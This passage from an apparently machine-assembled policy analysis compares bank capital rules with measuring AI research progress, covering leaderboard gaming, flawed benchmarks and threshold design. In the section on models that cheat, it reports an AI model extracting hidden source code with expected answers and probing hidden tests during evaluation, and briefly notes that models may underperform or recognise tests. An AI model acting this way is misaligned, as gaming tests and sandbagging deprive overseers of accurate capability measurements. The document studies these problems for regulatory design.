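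### Simpler limits after 2008

After the financial crisis, regulators kept the risk weights but added limits that depend less on banks' judgement. Basel III introduced an international leverage ratio, which is a bank's capital divided by its total assets, with a minimum of 3%. In the opening example this ratio is 8% whatever risk weights the bank's model produces. In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on an output floor, under which a bank's risk-weighted assets can't be less than 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. If the standard weights give 100 and the model gives 60, the bank has to count 72.5, and its risk-weighted capital ratio is 11.0% instead of 13.3%.

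Neither limit would stop the bank in the opening example. Its model gives 80, which is above the floor, and its leverage ratio is still 6.4% after it replaces 1.6 of its capital with debt. The limits catch extreme cases but leave banks a good deal of room for optimistic estimates. A 3% leverage ratio requires more capital than the 8% rule only when the average risk weight is below 37.5% (0.08 × 0.375 = 0.03).

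Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) defend having several capital requirements by citing the Tinbergen rule, the economic principle that each policy goal needs its own tool. The risk-weighted ratio requires more capital when a bank takes more risk, while the leverage ratio limits a bank's total holdings relative to its capital.

#### Shrinking for a day

Even a simple ratio can mislead if the bank knows when the regulator will measure it. Suppose a bank has capital of 4 and assets of 140, a leverage ratio of 2.9%. If it lets 10 of overnight loans expire on the last day of the quarter, it reports a ratio of 4/130, or 3.1%, and it can lend the money again the next morning.

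*Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets* (Benjamin Munyan, 2015) documented this using confidential daily data on a large part of the US market for repo (short-term loans backed by securities). Banks from outside the United States withdrew an average of $170 billion at the end of each quarter, about a tenth of that market. US banks had less reason to do so because their leverage rules used quarterly averages. The data come from before the Basel III ratio took full effect, but the problem persisted, and in 2018 the Basel Committee warned banks that such "window-dressing" was unacceptable.

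In this case the reported number was accurate, and the bank did shrink for a day. An AI company could do something similar by finishing a model just after a reporting date. A rule that used averages or unannounced dates would make this harder.

#### Which ratio predicted failure?

*The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a speech by two Bank of England officials, compared the two ratios of about 100 large banks at the end of 2006 with what happened to those banks in the crisis. The leverage ratio was a statistically significant predictor of which banks failed, and the risk-weighted ratio was not. The title refers to how a dog can catch a frisbee by following a simple rule, without solving the physics of its flight. The speech argues that a complex rule fitted to past data can do worse than a simple one in a system that nobody understands well.

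Later evidence partly supports them. In *Predicting bank failures*, Yang studied 417 failures between 2008 and 2012. The leverage ratio better predicted the failure of large banks, but both ratios helped to predict the failure of smaller ones. Aikman and colleagues found that simple indicators such as leverage often did better than complex ones for large banks in several countries. Their simulations suggest that simple methods are more likely to outperform complex ones when data are scarce and extreme outcomes are fairly common, conditions that also apply to AI research.

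A 2012 version of *The manipulation of Basel risk-weights* found that, for banks under Basel II, the risk-weighted ratio was the better predictor when the risk of a crisis was low, and the leverage ratio was better when it was high. For banks outside Basel II, the two ratios did about equally well in both conditions. So risk weights did contain useful information, but it was least reliable in a crisis, when regulators most need to know which banks will fail.

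#### In defence of risk weights

The leverage ratio also creates a perverse incentive to replace safe assets with riskier ones. Suppose that, after expected losses, a bank earns 0.2 a year on 100 of government bonds and 1.5 on 100 of business loans. Under a 3% leverage ratio alone, it needs capital of 3 for either, so its return on capital is about 7% on the bonds and 50% on the loans. Risk weights reduce this incentive by requiring capital of 8 for the loans, which lowers their return to 19%.

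Banks made this argument forcefully in the United States. *Setting the record straight on why leverage ratio must change*, an American Banker opinion piece that draws on a bank trade group's research, argues that the leverage ratio is a flawed measure of risk. It says that US regulators set the requirement for the largest banks at twice the Basel III level, high enough to constrain some of them directly. The trade group had an interest in lower requirements, but the incentive it complained about is real.

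In *The Leverage Ratio, Risk-Taking and Bank Stability*, Grill, Lang and Smith used a theoretical model and a large sample of EU banks to study how a leverage requirement affects risk-taking. They found that the banks it constrains take slightly more risk, but the extra capital more than makes up for this, and highly leveraged banks become significantly less likely to fail. This is good evidence for combining a leverage ratio with risk weights, but weaker evidence for relying on the leverage ratio alone.

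Infobae's *Las autoridades de Estados Unidos aprueban la reforma de capital* (2026) reports that US regulators have since loosened the leverage requirement for the largest banks, in a reform announced in November 2025, so that it would not discourage low-risk business such as trading US government bonds. The requirement for these banks' deposit-taking subsidiaries is now at most 4%. The reform lowers the parent companies' required capital by less than 2%.

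### The rules in late 2026

Eighteen years after the crisis, the response to it is still incomplete. The EU has applied most of Basel III since January 2025 and is raising the output floor in steps to 72.5% in 2030. It has twice postponed new rules for trading risk, now due on 1 January 2027, because other major jurisdictions were late. The law allowed no further delay, so in June 2026 the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* announced a multiplier that would offset the extra capital the rules require for three years. Parliament and the member states could still object, and in August the EU's banking authority, the EBA (2026), described the measure as under scrutiny.

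The new trading rules still let banks use their own models, but few European banks seem eager to. Bautzer (2026), in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*, reports that the temporary relief has done little to encourage them. If regulators make self-assessment strict enough to trust, some firms may prefer the standard formula.

The UK has scheduled most of its remaining Basel III rules for January 2027, but it is also lowering requirements. The Standard's *Bank of England to cut capital requirements for UK-focused lenders* reports that the Bank announced plans in November that, combined with earlier proposals for a lower leverage requirement, would cut major banks' capital requirements by half a percentage point. Banks had complained that overlapping rules counted the same risks more than once.

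The United States went furthest in restricting internal models. Its largest banks must calculate their risk-weighted ratio twice, once with standard weights and once with their own models, and meet the stricter result. In March 2026, regulators proposed to abolish the model-based calculation and use a single, more detailed set of standard rules. Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* says the proposals would also cut the largest banks' requirement for the highest-quality capital by up to 4.8%. Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* notes that one aim of the standard rules for trading and operational risk is to avoid the models' uncertainty and volatility. On 1 December, Federal Reserve Vice Chair Michelle Bowman told Congress that she expected the central bank to finalise the rules that month (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*).

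Regulators can therefore take the calculation away from banks without asking them for more capital, as the US regulators chose to do. The European delays also show that slow progress in one country can give another a reason to wait. This would be a greater problem for rules on AI research if companies could move that research abroad.

### AI companies compared with banks

An AI company that rates its own research automation is in much the same position as a bank that models its own risk. Anthropic does this with an index in which its own models do the rating. The company knows more than the regulator, gains from a favourable figure, and has several defensible ways of calculating it. It has to choose the baseline years for its rate of progress, just as a bank, as Begley and colleagues point out, has to decide how many years of market data to put into its value-at-risk model.

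The comparison should make AI regulators cautious about approving a method and then trusting the results. German supervisors examined each model before banks could use it, and the models still understated defaults. The shading model predicts that companies will report less honestly when they have more to gain, as banks did. But a distorted measure can remain useful. The risk-weighted ratio still predicted bank failure reasonably well when the risk of a crisis was low.

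Banking and AI research differ in large ways, and most of the differences make AI research harder to regulate. The leverage ratio can do without the bank's own risk model because a bank's total assets come from accounts that an outside auditor has checked under common accounting standards. No accounting standard defines how much of a company's computing power goes into research, and the company could call the same training run research or product development. Even a crude backstop measure would need definitions first.

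Banks also share a definition of default, which normally includes a borrower falling 90 days behind on payments. Behn and colleagues could therefore compare a predicted default rate of 1% with an actual rate of 1.7% and conclude that the prediction was wrong. If a company says that AI led 26% of its research, no later event confirms or refutes the figure. A regulator would have to find a decision that reveals what the company believes, as interest rates on German loans did for banks. One such decision is how much computing power the company gives to AI for its own researchers.

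Yang had data on 417 bank failures from a five-year period, enough to compare the two ratios for large and small banks separately. AI research has no comparable record of disasters, so nobody can test whether a simple measure of its pace would predict them better than a sophisticated one.

Capital also protects a bank even when the ratio is wrong. The bank that held 6.4 instead of 8 had less protection than it should have, but it could still absorb a loss of 6. A report on AI research provides no such buffer, so if a company's figure is slightly too low and no duty begins, the public may get no protection from the rule.

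AI regulators have one advantage over bank supervisors. A bank wants to look safe to both its supervisor and its investors, so an optimistic risk model helps it with both, whereas an AI company may want its research to look slow to the regulator and fast to investors. This would be harder if the law required the company to use the same definitions with both audiences and punished it for misleading either.

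Regulators could also begin to collect the kind of record that banks already have by asking each company to forecast its score on a fixed index every quarter, with a range that should contain the actual score three times out of four. An outsider would have to check that the company had included its best model. The record would still grow slowly, with 16 forecasts in four years compared with about 1,000 daily tests of a bank's trading model. Over those 16 forecasts, an honest company with good forecasts would expect to miss 4 times, while a company whose scores exceeded its range half the time would expect to miss 8. If the regulator investigated any company with at least seven misses, it would investigate the second company about 77% of the time and the honest one about 8% of the time.

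## What happens to AI scores when something depends on them?

Banks understated their risk because a lower figure saved them money. AI companies have so far had little to gain from low scores, since high ones attract customers, recruits and investors. Most of the evidence on how incentives affect AI scores therefore comes from a time when companies wanted to look capable. That evidence still matters for a rule based on the rate of progress, because the rate is calculated from the difference between two scores, and an error in only one of them distorts it.

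### Publishing only the best score

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. Its operator, LMArena, converts the votes into scores with a formula much like the one for chess ratings:

chance that A beats B = 1/(1 + 10^(−(A − B)/400))

A model that leads by 100 points should win about 64% of its comparisons.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined data on about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that a few companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the score of the one they preferred. For early 2025, it counted 27 private versions from Meta, just before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google.

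To see how much this could help, they submitted two identical copies of one model. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the identical copies had overlapping error margins, so the gap was only noise. That is true, but a company that publishes its best result benefits from noise. A margin of about 21 points either way implies a standard deviation of about 11, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. LMArena estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new users vote. The two estimates are compatible because more votes reduce the noise.

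The larger gains in the paper deserve less weight. Singh and colleagues put the simulated gain at about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. As LMArena pointed out, the result also depends on how widely the simulated scores vary, which was the researchers' own assumption.

New votes remove luck from a model's score, but they don't correct for a model that suits the test better than it suits other work. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in training from zero to 70%, the win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits elsewhere. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not apply to human voters.

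LMArena also thinks it is good for companies to find out which version people like best. This is reasonable for choosing a chatbot, but it distorts measurements of progress when companies test more versions over time. Given the noise described above, a company that tested one version last year and 27 this year would add about 22 points to its apparent improvement.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena says its testing rules have been public since March 2024, but it promised to state explicitly that every provider may test several versions. This suggests that the old rules didn't make that clear. LMArena also plans to mark the scores of some heavily tested models as provisional until those models have 2,000 new votes.

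LMArena had first replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison found this disappointing, because a company can release whichever version scored highest.

### Faulty tests and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems from 12 open-source projects. A model gets a description of the problem and the code as it stood before the fix, and its solution must pass tests it can't see. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, with three experts checking each problem, and describes tracking this kind of ability as an important part of its Preparedness Framework.

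By February 2026 progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tests were responsible, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required specific implementation details, such as a function name that wasn't in the description. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description didn't mention.

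That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full set. A model that solved everything else would score about 84%, so the best models were already close to the highest score they could reach without lucky guesses or inside knowledge. This benchmark would barely have shown a doubling in the speed of research.

Some models had inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and while working on one of them, it recalled a detail from the release notes for a later version of the software. Those 31 problems account for 6 percentage points of the score, as much as scores had improved in the previous six months, although the model may have solved some of them by guessing well.

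OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to test what they had memorized. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem text word for word. OpenAI published examples but not the number of affected problems, so outsiders cannot correct the scores for memorization. The leak may well have been accidental, since the problems and their solutions are public and companies train models on public code.

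OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in which it had found fewer leaks. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a public set of 731 tasks in several programming languages and says the set should give a clearer signal. But in July, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and warns that such flaws can distort the case for a model's safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

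A regulator who followed OpenAI's February advice and wrote SWE-bench Pro into a rule would have needed a replacement benchmark within five months. Scores can also stay flat despite real progress because tests are faulty, or rise because models have memorised leaked answers.

### Models that cheat

A model can also cheat during the test. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. When METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it used intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

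METR normally counts cheating as failure. It also calculated the results with those attempts excluded and with them counted as successes. The last column of the table is an illustration that assumes the best horizon a year earlier was 1.4 hours and that three doublings a year is normal.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Rate of progress over the year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
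| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Normal |
| Thrown out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 1.9 times normal |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Over 2.5 times normal |

Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes more than four and a half doublings, or about 18 months of progress at one doubling every four months. Whether progress crossed a threshold set at double the normal rate would therefore depend on how the evaluator scored the cheating.

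None of the three ways of scoring cheating is reliable. If cheating counts as failure, a model gets no credit for tasks it could have solved honestly, but if it counts as success, the model gets credit for software work it never did. Throwing the attempts out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The wording of the instructions can also change how often a model cheats, so two careful evaluators could get different results even if they score cheating the same way.

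METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models, based partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The trend was reasonable supporting evidence for METR's purpose, but a regulator looking for a break in the trend could not use it this way, because they would be using the trend as evidence that the trend had not changed.

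OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Two scores on the same day

Even an honest model's score on a sound test can vary greatly with the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, and models score higher if they use fewer moves. On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

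ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter also uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condense long conversations. The two headline scores came from different levels of reasoning effort. At the highest effort, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. With reasoning effort set to none, it scored 35.2% and 96.7%, respectively.

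OpenAI had already complained about the older set-up in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). According to the paper, the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and eventually dropped the model's oldest moves. Changing two settings raised the same model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

The standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and the other comes closer to how people use the model. It is a mistake to compare a score from one with a score from the other. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% from the non-standard harness with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the standard one. That comparison gives an improvement of 92 percentage points, but the improvement was 55 points with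 the standard harness for both models.

OpenAI put the 99.9% in its launch announcement. If a score of 70% had required a licence, the company would have had a reason to prefer the standard harness, and it could have defended that choice as fair.

### When it pays to look slow

A trigger would give companies the opposite motive, to understate their progress. Chan and colleagues warn that a company might understate how much of its research it has automated because it fears government intervention. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, makes a similar point about capability scores. It proposes that the government limit how much computing power companies can use for research and adjust the limits as capabilities change. It expects that some companies might try to game the capability measure to avoid tighter limits.

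None of the cases above shows a company lowering a figure to escape a rule, so this motive is an inference for every measure in the table. In some cases, people have observed that the figure can change in this way for other reasons.

| Measure | What could make progress look slower at the same research speed | Has anyone observed the effect on the figure? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ECI slope | Later releases, or keeping the best models for internal use | Yes. Adding unreleased models raised METR's figure for Anthropic |
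| Time horizon | A weaker test set-up, stricter scoring or a faster baseline | Yes, for scoring and baselines. For the set-up, only on other tests |
| Share of work led by AI | Moving automated tasks into another category | No, inferred |
| Staff surveys | Asking about a different comparison | Yes. Anthropic's answers vary widely with the comparison |
| Compute shares | Relabelling work, or buying it from a contractor | No, inferred |
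| Cause of the speed-up | Crediting more of the gain to computing power | The ambiguity is real, but its use to avoid a duty is inferred |

#### Capability scores

The public ECI covers only released models, so the leading company can slow the index's growth by delaying releases. Suppose that company's models improve by 30 points a year, twice the old rate. If it releases models immediately at the start of the year but six months late by the end, the public score rises by only 15 points that year, the same as at the old rate.

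The trick works only while the delay is growing. If the company keeps releasing its models six months late, the public score will again rise by 30 points the next year. To hide the doubling for three years, the company would have to delay its releases by a year and a half, and a competitor would probably overtake it before then. Delaying releases is therefore a better way to postpone a duty than to avoid it, though a year's postponement may be all the company needs.

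The company could also test several versions of a model and release one that scored poorly, the reverse of what Meta did on Chatbot Arena. It would lose little by doing this if the versions' scores differed only by luck.

A small change to the test can substantially lower a model's measured time horizon. Based on the earlier figures for Claude Opus 4.5, its horizon would halve if a weaker set-up reduced its success rate on tasks as long as its original horizon from 50% to 40%. A year with six doublings would then appear to have five. If three doublings a year is normal, measured progress would fall from 2 times the normal rate to 1.67 times. A company could also lower this ratio by asking for the faster baseline, which starts in 2023 instead of 2019.

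Models can also underperform on tests or recognise that they are being tested, so a low score is weaker evidence of a model's ability than a high score achieved without cheating.

#### Automation and surveys

The share of research that AI leads depends on what counts as research. Suppose AI leads 26 of every 100 research tasks, as it did at Anthropic in August. If the company reclassifies 15 of those 26 as product engineering, AI leads 11 of the remaining 85, or 13%. The reported share halves even though everyone is doing the same work.

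The company might not need to lie, because a tool that speeds up its experiments may also go into a product. Employees also have their own reasons to choose one label over another. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers might play down AI's part in important decisions to protect their reputations.

Changing a single question can alter staff survey results even more. In October, some of Anthropic's staff estimated a twelvefold gain over working without AI, twice the gain staff had reported with Mythos 5. A survey that asked only about the improvement over Mythos 5 might get an answer of about two, which a company facing a licence requirement would prefer.

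A survey can also miss tasks that AI has already taken over. Chan and colleagues note that researchers may stop thinking of these tasks as part of their job and leave them out of their answers. The reported gain could then level off while automation continued, even if the company wrote the survey in good faith.

#### Computing power

A company's total computing power is fairly hard to fake, but how it divides that total between uses is much easier to change. Suppose a company uses 20% of its computing power to run AI agents for its own researchers and 40% to serve customers, a ratio of one to two. If a contractor took over a quarter of the agents' work and bought the AI it needed from the company as an ordinary customer, the shares would become 15% and 45%, a ratio of one to three, while the company got the same research done.

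AI Futures Project expects some gaming of its own proposal, which would require companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power on outside customers. An outside firm could use a company's models to generate training data and sell it back to the company. Companies could also label capabilities research as safety research, because much research improves both and a regulator would find it hard to separate them.

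A company that could not hide its faster progress might still attribute more of it to computing power and less to AI. In the earlier example, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year, with 3-fold growth in training computation and a 27-fold improvement in algorithms. The company might argue that its count should include the computation it uses to refine models after their main training run, and that total computation therefore grew 9-fold. The same models would then reflect only a 9-fold improvement in algorithms, which is twice the normal pace instead of three times.

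### Pressure from investors and customers

Investors and customers create the opposite incentive, because they reward visible progress. Chan and colleagues expect companies with strong results to publish them for marketing and recruitment. A company that held back its best model to stay under a threshold would lose sales, and its researchers might leave for a competitor that seemed to be ahead.

This pressure is strongest for public test scores, which customers use to compare companies' models. It does less to keep companies honest in their internal records, since hardly any customers choose a chatbot by how much computing power its maker gives its researchers. Some internal figures might embarrass a company even if no rule depended on them. Chan and colleagues suggest that evidence of AI outperforming mixed teams of people and AI could alarm the public about unemployment or a loss of control.

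The two pressures also act on different quantities. Customers care whether this year's model is the best available, while the trigger depends on a change in the rate of progress. A company could therefore advertise a record score and still tell its regulator that the trend had hardly changed, if it measured the trend from a favorable starting date.

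## How long does a threshold keep its meaning?

A threshold can go out of date even when every company reports honestly, because AI changes while the number in the rule stays the same. The longest-running example in AI law is the threshold for training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. It applies to a level rather than a rate, but regulators have used it long enough to see how its meaning changes over time.

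### Training compute

In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI required companies to report on models that took more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) to train. No known model had reached that number. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 uses the same number to define a frontier model. EU negotiators settled on a lower threshold, 10²⁵, in December 2023. GPT-4, the leading model at the time, had taken about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations by Epoch AI's estimate, roughly twice the EU threshold and a fifth of the American one.

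Lawmakers used compute as a proxy for capability. The preamble to the EU AI Act, on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, says that training compute was "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" when the law took effect. It adds that people may understand a model's full abilities better after its release, whereas a developer can estimate the compute before training. The law therefore presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities", and lets the Commission designate other equally capable models.

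By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the EU threshold and another 22 that might be. The first model above 10²⁶ in its data was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, counting only notable ones.

These counts are rough because many developers don't disclose their compute, so Epoch AI has to infer it from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that large could put Gemini 1.5 Pro, at an estimated 1.6 × 10²⁵, on either side of the EU threshold. Epoch AI did not use the method on some newer models, since better algorithms would make their compute look higher than it was. An outsider checking a compute threshold may therefore have to estimate compute from capability, even though the threshold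 was meant to use compute as a proxy for capability.

#### Why the same number means less

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If that compute falls 3-fold a year, which is the low estimate, a training run that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The table shows how this rate and the higher estimates would affect a threshold of 10²⁵.

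| Efficiency gain per year | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough | Compute needed after three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | 25 months | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 2.4 × 10²¹ |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ |

Gains as fast as those in the bottom row probably can't continue for three years, because developers could then match a GPT-4-class model with far less compute than GPT-2 took in 2019. But even at the rate in the top row, a fixed threshold becomes obsolete within a few years.

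*The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that regulators must lower the threshold if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. That is right if the threshold marks a fixed level of danger. However, the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, a standard that rises whenever a more capable model appears. A single threshold can't track both this standard and a fixed level of danger. To keep up with the standard, the EU might have to raise the threshold, since training Grok-3 took 46 times as much compute as the threshold.

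Developers have also found ways to improve a model after its main training run. In 2025, Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had taken less compute to train than GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker OpenAI model, because OpenAI had concentrated on the later stages of training. Ranking the two by training compute would therefore have placed the weaker model higher, though Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary.

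Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with further training, causes a similar problem. The EU counts it towards the total compute, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that it typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. Fine-tuning can therefore change what a model does while hardly changing the total. The same paper quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

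A model can also do better if it uses more compute on each question, known as inference compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the existing compute rules attaches a duty to inference. One repair, from *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), is to approximate capability by combining the two:

capability ≈ *a* × log(training compute) + *b* × log(inference compute)

If *a* and *b* were equal, a model with a tenth of another's training compute could match it by using ten times as much inference compute. The paper presents this as an imperfect approximation. A regulator would have to estimate *a* and *b*, which would change as developers taught models to use inference better. Users also determine much of the inference compute after release, too late for a rule that applies during training.

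#### What happens after a model is built

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, extend this criticism from compute thresholds to any rule that relies mainly on examining a model before its release. They describe three kinds of improvement that need no better base model:

- Inference gain comes from more computation per question. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the pieces of text a model processes.
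- Systems gain comes from the tools and software around a model. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, found a previously unknown security flaw.
- Asset gain comes from something the developer doesn't have, such as a government's classified data.

A developer can test for the first two, but it can't try everything users will invent. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers estimate what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, instead of looking for its absolute limit.

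One objection is that the base model still matters most, because the impressive systems were built on models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues accept that rules about models are still necessary, but reply that as cheaper models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level even if only the best models can go beyond it. Most of the group work at Google DeepMind, which could benefit if responsibility shifted towards the companies that build on its models, though the group would also put duties on developers as organisations.

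A rule about the speed of AI research applies to a whole organisation, so it avoids the question of which model to count. But Goemans and colleagues warn that such rules can turn into box-ticking and, if they require a licence, favour established companies.

#### Compute as a first filter

Compute can still help regulators decide which models to examine. It is easy to measure and available early, and using it as a filter spares small developers from expensive tests. *Beyond Training* cites defenders of thresholds who accept that regulators also need capability evaluations and monitoring after release.

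If the threshold is too low, an evaluation can still clear a harmless model, but if it is too high, a dangerous model may never be evaluated. Efficiency gains tend to make a fixed threshold too high over time, so a regulator using compute to decide which models to evaluate should prefer to set it low.

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when algorithmic or hardware improvements make this necessary, but it sets no timetable or formula. The threshold is still 10²⁵ in the 27 July 2026 version on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, almost two years after the law entered into force. At 3-fold a year, efficiency would have improved almost 9-fold in that time. California's technology department must review the definitions in SB 53 every year from 2027, but can only recommend changes.

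### Tests that become too easy

Capability tests can age faster than compute thresholds. On 29 January 2026, METR (2026) introduced its current set of tasks for measuring time horizons and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. In its progress report for February, METR described the new set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models were close to the limit of what it could measure. On 8 May, 14 weeks after introducing the set, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

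Longer tasks would help only briefly. If the horizon doubles every four months from 16 hours, it reaches 128 hours after one year, 1,024 after two and about 8,200 after three, which is roughly four years of full-time work. METR could hardly pay people to complete such tasks just to time them, so it would have to estimate their length. METR (2026) found that its existing estimates are fairly rough, with about 80% falling within a factor of four of the true length.

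The measurements become less dependable even before a model reaches the limit. When Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes, METR recalculated it as if the model had completed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell to 9 hours, even though this hypothetical model was strictly better. This happens because METR fits one curve to all the results. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, so it stays above 50% for longer and gives a higher horizon. With few long tasks to correct the curve, results on very short tasks can affect the estimate for very long ones.

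METR also recalculated the horizon without its public tasks, which make up roughly 15% of the total, and the estimate fell by 40% to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a few research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. METR found no sign that the model had memorised these tasks, and Anthropic said it had not trained on them.

An index of many benchmarks can last longer because its operator can keep adding harder ones. Epoch AI's *Overview* counted 41 benchmarks in the ECI in June 2026. How long each one stays useful depends on how steeply its scores rise with ability. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model must gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on the WeirdML benchmark, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. At 14 points a year, the leading models would cover that range in two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI. If the rate of progress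 doubled, both times would halve, so the benchmarks would saturate fastest during the speed-up that a regulator wanted to measure.

The ECI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%. If new benchmarks came too slowly, the strongest model could be missing from the index.

### When old results change

Evaluators sometimes find mistakes in a benchmark. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, because 42% of the problems had errors. The hardest group went from 50 problems to 43. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on that group, and Epoch AI considered the group saturated. Scores on the old and new versions aren't directly comparable because the problems are different.

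METR's correction of March 2026 reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The earlier calculation had penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. The flatter curves lowered the 50% horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones, so the mistake also made progress look faster than it was.

The correction could have changed a company's legal duties. On 20 February, METR published a horizon of about 14 hours 30 minutes for Opus 4.6, and the corrected figure in March was 11 hours 59 minutes. If a law had required a report once a model reached 12 hours, Anthropic would have had to file one in February, although the corrected figure put the model one minute below the threshold.

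A rate can change in the same way. Suppose three doublings a year is normal, a duty begins at six, and a company's best horizon rises from 15 minutes to 16 hours in a year. That is 64-fold growth, or exactly six doublings, so the duty applies. If the evaluator then lowers only the latest result by 20%, to 12.8 hours, growth falls to 51-fold, or 5.7 doublings. The rate is now 1.9 times normal, and the duty no longer applies.

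Corrections matter more over short periods. If the company had gone from 4 to 16 hours in four months, the same correction would reduce its speed-up from 2 times the normal rate to 1.7. An upward correction could reveal that a company had failed to carry out a duty nobody knew it had.

ECI scores change even when nobody has made a mistake. Epoch AI calculates all the scores together, so new benchmark results can alter the scores of old models. OpenAI's o1, for example, scored 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one. Epoch AI also changed its statistical method on 4 November 2026 to give better-justified margins of error, according to its *Our latest work*.

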